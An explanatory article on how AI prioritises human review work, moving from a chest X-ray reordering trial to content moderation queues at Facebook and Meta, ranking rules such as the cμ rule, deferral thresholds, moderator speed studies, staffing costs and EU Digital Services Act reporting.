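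The null result probably occurred because reporting was not the main delay. In April 2025, patients in England typically waited 2 days for a chest X-ray report and 15 for a chest CT. In an earlier study by members of the same team, staff reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones for a CT scan the same day. That cut the median time to a lung cancer diagnosis from 63 days to 32. Woznitza and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use AI to reorder X-rays in this setting.

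Reordering also can't help when the radiologist reads a flagged X-ray sooner and still misses the cancer. Of the 558 people in the trial who were diagnosed with lung cancer, 53 had an X-ray that the AI classified as abnormal and the radiologist classified as normal. Their median time to diagnosis was 106 days, compared with 38 days when both classified it as abnormal. A second look at such X-rays might find some cancers months earlier, but it would take far more radiologist time than changing the order. The AI's output and the radiologist's report differed in some way on 30% of all X-rays, and expert reviewers found something to act on in about a quarter of these.

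## Review queues in content moderation

Most posts on a large social platform are never checked by a person, whereas in most of the radiology examples someone eventually reads every scan. *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation* (Lykouris and Weng, 2024) cites 2023 figures of about 60 billion Facebook posts a month and 15,000 reviewers. If those reviewers had tried to look at every post, they would have had about 0.15 seconds for each.

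*QUEST* (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021) describes how Facebook's review queues work. A review job begins when a user reports a post or when a classifier, a program that scores posts for likely violations, flags it. Two reports about one post can create two jobs, and a report about a whole page can create separate jobs for its posts. The system sorts jobs into queues by language, region and suspected violation, and each moderator works only on the queues they have the skills for. The moderator can leave the post up, act against it or pass it to someone else. Some videos return to the queue later for another check.

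According to Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020), the company's software may remove a post without human review if it rates a violation as nearly certain. It ranks less certain cases for human reviewers instead of presenting them in the order they arrived. Meta, Facebook's parent company, lists three factors in the ranking: how severe the possible harm is, how fast the post is spreading and how likely it is to break the rules.

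A harmful post does more damage the longer it stays visible and spreads. Facebook (2019) therefore measures prevalence, the share of views that go to violating posts, instead of the share of posts that violate. Prevalence includes harm from undetected posts, wrong decisions, and posts waiting for review.

Moderators also have to apply rules whose meaning people dispute, whereas a tumour is either present or absent. Trained annotators agree only moderately on which posts are hate speech, so some of a moderator's apparent errors are disagreements about the label.

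### Why the likeliest violation may not come first

In this hypothetical queue, a moderator has 30 abusive comments and one misleading video to review. The violations are equally severe, and views arrive at a steady rate until the moderator finishes the review.

| | Each comment | Video |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a violation | 90% | 30% |
| Views per minute | 10 | 400 |
| Expected harmful views per minute | 9 | 120 |
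| Review time | 1 minute | 2 minutes |

A moderator who starts with the most likely violations reaches the video after half an hour. By the end, the expected number of harmful views across the 31 posts is 8,025. Reviewing the video first delays every comment by two minutes but reduces the total to 4,965.

The general rule comes from comparing two neighbouring jobs. Let c be a post's expected harmful views per minute and s its review time. If post 1 goes first, post 2 waits s₁ minutes longer and collects c₂s₁ more harmful views. In the opposite order, post 1 collects c₁s₂ more. Post 1 should therefore go first if

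c₁/s₁ > c₂/s₂

Queueing theorists call this the cμ rule, where μ is the rate at which a reviewer finishes jobs, or 1/s. The video scores 60 and each comment scores 9, so the video goes first. If the video took 20 minutes to review, it would score only 6, and the comments would go first.

Makhijani and colleagues explain why Facebook can't rely on the standard version of this rule. The rate at which a post gains views changes over time, nobody knows how severe a post is before reviewing it, and work sometimes arrives faster than moderators can handle it. The last problem changes what the team should maximise, because if moderators will never reach the end of the queue, they also need to consider how many views a post has left. A video that is spreading quickly but will be forgotten in ten minutes may be less worth reviewing than a slower one that people will watch for a month.

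### Putting several risk scores on one scale

Meta has many classifiers, and a score of 0.8 from one may mean something different from a score of 0.8 from another. It once gave each type of violation a fixed share of reviewer time, which could not adapt when the violations changed. It then moved to a single model for all types, which was more accurate overall but less precise than the specialised models on some of them. Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, describe a system that combines the specialised scores. It works as follows:

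1. The system divides each classifier's scores into bands.
2. For each band, it compares the scores with the severity that moderators actually found and calculates a multiplier.
3. It multiplies each new score by the multiplier for its band, and uses the highest result as the post's estimated severity.

Suppose posts that the hate speech classifier scores at 0.8 have an average severity of 0.2, counting harmless posts as zero, so the classifier's multiplier is 0.25. If posts that a nudity classifier scores at 0.5 have an average severity of 0.4, its multiplier is 0.8. The nudity post then ranks higher, at 0.4 against 0.2, despite its lower raw score.

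The system only has verdicts on posts that moderators reviewed, so it also raises the estimate for bands with few verdicts. This sends some uncertain posts to moderators, whose verdicts show whether the classifier is right about them. The system updates its multipliers every five minutes and gives older verdicts less weight, because people who post forbidden material change their wording to avoid detection. After the 2021 European football final, for example, a wave of racist comments used particular emojis that were harmless elsewhere. Meta quickly added a simple rule to detect these comments, and the system could learn from new verdicts how much weight to give it.

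Meta measures the benefit of removing a violating post by its "integrity value":

(predicted future views + constant) × severity

The constant keeps severe posts with small audiences from ranking too low in the queue. With a constant of 100, a post with severity 10 and 50 expected views has a value of 1,500, and one with severity 1 and 1,000 expected views has a value of 1,100. Without the constant, the second post would rank higher. The system orders the queue by how fast this value is changing, which is similar to the cμ rule, but the formula doesn't include review time. Makhijani and colleagues describe a measure that does: the bad experiences a review prevents relative to its cost and effort.

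In a test in August 2021, the new ranking achieved 13% more integrity value than the single model did with the same reviewer capacity. The 95% interval runs from 0.9% to 25.2%, so the real gain could be very small. The measure also depends on Meta's own view predictions and severity weights. Avadhanula and colleagues estimate that the old ranking would have needed about 780,000 more reviewer hours a year to match the new one. That is around 390 full-time jobs, or 2.6% of a workforce of 15,000. Extra reviewers would work on lower-ranked posts, so a 13% gain should take more than 13% more hours. The estimate therefore probably covers only part of Meta's review work.

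### Queues that are almost full

Trying a new queue arrangement on real moderators is risky, and a randomised test can mislead because the same people work on several queues. Makhijani and colleagues therefore built a simulator that replays past jobs, shifts and view counts under different rules.

In one example, managers consider moving a queue to a review centre in Texas. Total reviewer time stays at 1,660 hours, while the work rises by 3%, from 1,601 hours to 1,653. The average time from a job's arrival to a decision rises much more, from 189 seconds to 1,343. The simple waiting formula given earlier, ρ/(1 − ρ), predicts a similar jump, from 27 when reviewers are busy 96.4% of the time to 236 when they are busy 99.6% of the time. A classifier that sends slightly more false flags to a nearly full queue could therefore do much more harm by delaying decisions than by taking up reviewers'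 time.

The simulator also compared two ways of dividing reviewers' time between groups of queues. One always took jobs from the most important group first, and the other reserved 40% of picks for a less important group. Strict priority prevented more harm when reviewers were scarce, but reserving picks did better when there were more reviewers. A platform that adds or loses reviewers may therefore need to change how it divides their time.

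Makhijani and colleagues count the time a job is open on a reviewer's screen and subtract periods without mouse or keyboard activity. This removes breaks, but it may also leave out time the reviewer spent thinking or watching a video.

### Deciding what joins the queue

A platform must choose which posts enter the review queue before it can rank them. Lykouris and Weng analyse that choice together with the ranking and the AI's learning. In their model, the AI first decides whether to keep or remove each post, and then whether a person should check that decision. Many platforms send people the posts whose estimated harm falls between two fixed thresholds. Lykouris and Weng object that this ignores the backlog and how much a review could improve the decision. For example, if a type of post is always slightly harmful, checking one gains nothing, even though its estimated harm is close to the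 line between keeping and removing it.

Their rule, like the queue-aware deferral rule described earlier, becomes stricter as the queue grows. It admits a post if

β × r × ℓ ≥ Q

Here r is the expected loss per period from the AI's best guess, ℓ is the number of periods people will keep seeing the post, Q is the number of similar posts already waiting, and β is a weight the operator chooses.

One of their simulations has two types of post. Half of the first type are harmful, so the best guess loses an average of 0.5 per period. The second type is 95% harmful, so removing every post loses an average of only 0.05 per period. Posts of the first type last 10,000 periods and those of the second last 1,000, so their lifetime losses are 5,000 and 50. With the simulation's weight of about 0.007, a system given these figures would admit a post of the first type if up to 35 others were waiting, and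 one of the second type only if none were.

A system that has to learn the figures can fail to get the reviews it needs to learn them. Moderators in the model work on whichever type has the longer queue, and in the simulation that was always the first type. A version that only made optimistic guesses about unfamiliar posts had no posts of the second type reviewed in 100,000 periods, so it kept making wrong decisions about that type. Lykouris and Weng fix this by reserving one place at the front of the queue for a post whose verdict would help the AI learn.

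They point out that Meta's method also relies on optimistic guesses. But the simulated failure depends on arrival rates and a scheduling rule that they chose, so it doesn't show that Meta's moderators neglect any type of post. The model also assumes that moderators are always right and that a post does the same amount of harm in every period. The model supports adjusting the intake to the backlog and setting aside some reviews for learning, but a platform would have to find the right amounts itself.

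### How much harm a given staff can prevent

*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) proposes a score that measures the accuracy of the final decisions when people review a fixed number of posts, assuming that reviewers never make mistakes. The score accounts for limited staff, but it gives a post seen by ten people the same weight as one seen by a million.

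Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues (2026), in *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation*, weighted posts by exposure. They started with all 375 million public tweets from one day in September 2022, and annotators labelled a sample of 540,000. About 0.29% were hateful. Five months later, 80% of the hateful tweets were still online, and Twitter had removed violent hateful tweets no more often than other hateful tweets.

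No classifier could reliably identify which tweets to remove, but the best ones placed about half of the hateful tweets in the top 3.2% of scores. By these averages, a moderator reviewing that top group would find one hateful tweet in every 22, compared with one in 345 when choosing tweets at random.

Tonneau and colleagues then simulated moderators who reviewed tweets in order of a score combining predicted hatefulness with early engagement (likes, replies and shares). They measured the share of engagement with hateful tweets that the moderators would prevent, which is a form of recall at budget weighted by exposure. With the number of moderators the company reported, this share averaged 24.5% across six languages. About 1,000 moderators could prevent most of the exposure in German, while Arabic would need at least ten times as many because of its volume of tweets and weaker classifiers.

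Preventing 80% of the exposure in English would cost about 1.3% of the company's annual revenue, and doing so in all eight languages in the study would cost 7.9%. The researchers deliberately assumed a slow and expensive review process, so the true cost could be lower. But they also assumed that moderators reach a tweet shortly after someone posts it, and any delay would reduce the exposure prevented. The staffing figures come from late 2023, more than a year after the tweets, by which time the company had changed owners.

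### Seconds per post

If moderators could judge each post faster, the same staff could review more of the queue. The best evidence comes from *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024), in which 25 professional moderators at Snapchat each judged 2,400 posts in three sets of 800. In one set, the moderators saw only the post. In another, they also saw the policy rule that the post supposedly broke. In the third, they saw the post with the important words marked, for example to show whom it attacked and which words compared those people to animals. The order of the sets and the posts in each set varied.

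Showing the rule made no difference to speed. Marking the words cut the average review time by 1.34 seconds per post, from 18.14 seconds, with no significant change in accuracy. In eight hours of continuous reviewing, a moderator could then judge about 1,710 posts instead of 1,590. That is 8% more posts, but it would probably prevent less than 8% more harm, because the extra posts come from lower in the ranking.

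The effect varied between moderators. Marked words made 36% of them significantly faster and 12% slower, and the rest showed no clear change. All of those who slowed down had seen the marked posts first, so they may have been slower because they were still getting used to unfamiliar material. The differences in speed between moderators were also far larger than the effect of the marks on any one of them. Without marks, the fastest moderator took 6.6 seconds per post and the slowest took 45.

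A real tool might save less time. Calabrese and colleagues took the explanations from a human-annotated dataset because the best published model was too unreliable. They also edited some by hand, since they feared that trivial errors would lead moderators to ignore the explanations. They added some errors on purpose, but 80% of the posts were violations with a correct explanation. In a queue like the Twitter one, where most of the top-ranked posts don't break the rule, most of the explanations moderators saw would describe violations that hadn't occurred.

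Newer studies give less reason to expect large savings. *HateBuffer* (2025) tested a tool that protects moderators' mental health by hiding the target of a hateful comment or rewording the offensive parts. Accuracy was between 75% and 80% in every group, with no significant differences, but the groups that saw reworded comments took longer, whether or not they could reveal the original. A platform might reasonably accept slower reviews if the tool keeps moderators healthy and in the job, but a score based only on minutes would not include that benefit.

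*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) studied users who report illegal content, rather than the moderators who review it. When the AI was wrong, users made better decisions with an assistant that helped them weigh the evidence than with one that simply recommended an answer, but this help slowed them down when the AI was right. Users would spend the extra time, not moderators, so better reports could still save moderator attention. However, the study did not find that the assistant reliably improved users' explanations, the part of a report that a moderator would read.

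### What platforms have to disclose

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to report on their moderation. According to the European Commission's *How the Digital Services Act enhances transparency online*, the reports should include how much content a platform took down and the accuracy and error rate of its automated systems. The largest platforms must report every six months and describe their moderation teams, including the teams' language skills. Tonneau and colleagues could run their staffing simulation because X, formerly Twitter, had published its moderator numbers in such a report.

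Early transparency reports were hard to compare because each platform used its own format and categories. The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) announced the first reports in a common format, which make it easy to compare figures such as the number of decisions each platform made on scams.

The common format in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) also requires platforms to state the median time they took to act on notices of illegal content. As with handling times, a median doesn't show how long the longest delays were. It also gives every notice the same weight, however many people saw the post.

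To calculate how much harm a platform prevents per reviewer hour, an outsider would need:

- the reviewer hours spent on each type of violation, including time spent on posts that turned out to be harmless
- the number of violations those reviews confirmed
- the views that each violating post received before and after someone flagged it
- an estimate of the violations that everyone missed, from a random sample of views

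The Commission's summary of the required reports mentions only one of these, the error rate of automated systems, and does so indirectly. Staff numbers are a weak substitute for review hours because moderators may also train, label data or work on several languages. Facebook's prevalence figures cover missed violations but don't show how much reviewer time it took to keep prevalence at that level.

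Outsiders can measure some delays where a platform's data is open. *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (2026) measured how long the moderation service of the social network Bluesky took to label posts, and found that the delay differed sharply between labels that seemed automatic and those that probably involved more human oversight. The delay includes waiting as well as reviewing, so outsiders can't tell from it how many minutes a moderator spent.

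### Meta's narrower detection

In a January 2025 post titled "More speech and fewer mistakes", Meta announced that it would narrow its automated detection. If classifiers no longer look for a kind of violation, moderators will see it only after a user reports it.

The argument for the change is that automated systems are often wrong about rare violations. Tonneau and colleagues found that 0.29% of posts were hateful. At that rate, if a classifier removed 80% of hateful posts and just 1% of the others, four out of five removals would be mistakes. In their data, many of the false positives were rude posts that attacked no protected group, and others quoted hateful language without endorsing it. People who lose a legitimate post can't count on a quick correction. Meta has a separate queue for posts that its systems may be about to penalise wrongly, but moderators check it only when they have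 capacity, according to CYRILLA, an online database of digital rights law.

The case against relying on reports is that they arrive late and point to the wrong things. If nobody reports a post for six hours and it gets 500 views an hour, it has 3,000 views before it enters the queue. Members of a group may never report a hateful post they agree with. Meta had explained two months earlier that it no longer relied mainly on reports because moderators had often spent too much time on minor or harmless posts and too little on the most dangerous ones.

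Both arguments can be right, because a classifier can be too inaccurate to remove posts by itself and still be useful for ranking them. Tonneau and colleagues recommend ordering the queue by AI score and leaving the decision to people. For less serious violations, this would avoid most of the mistakes of automatic removal without waiting for someone to report the post. It would also take far more moderator time than either automatic removal or doing nothing. Moderators would review 22 tweets for each hateful one they found, which at 18 seconds per tweet is nearly seven minutes.
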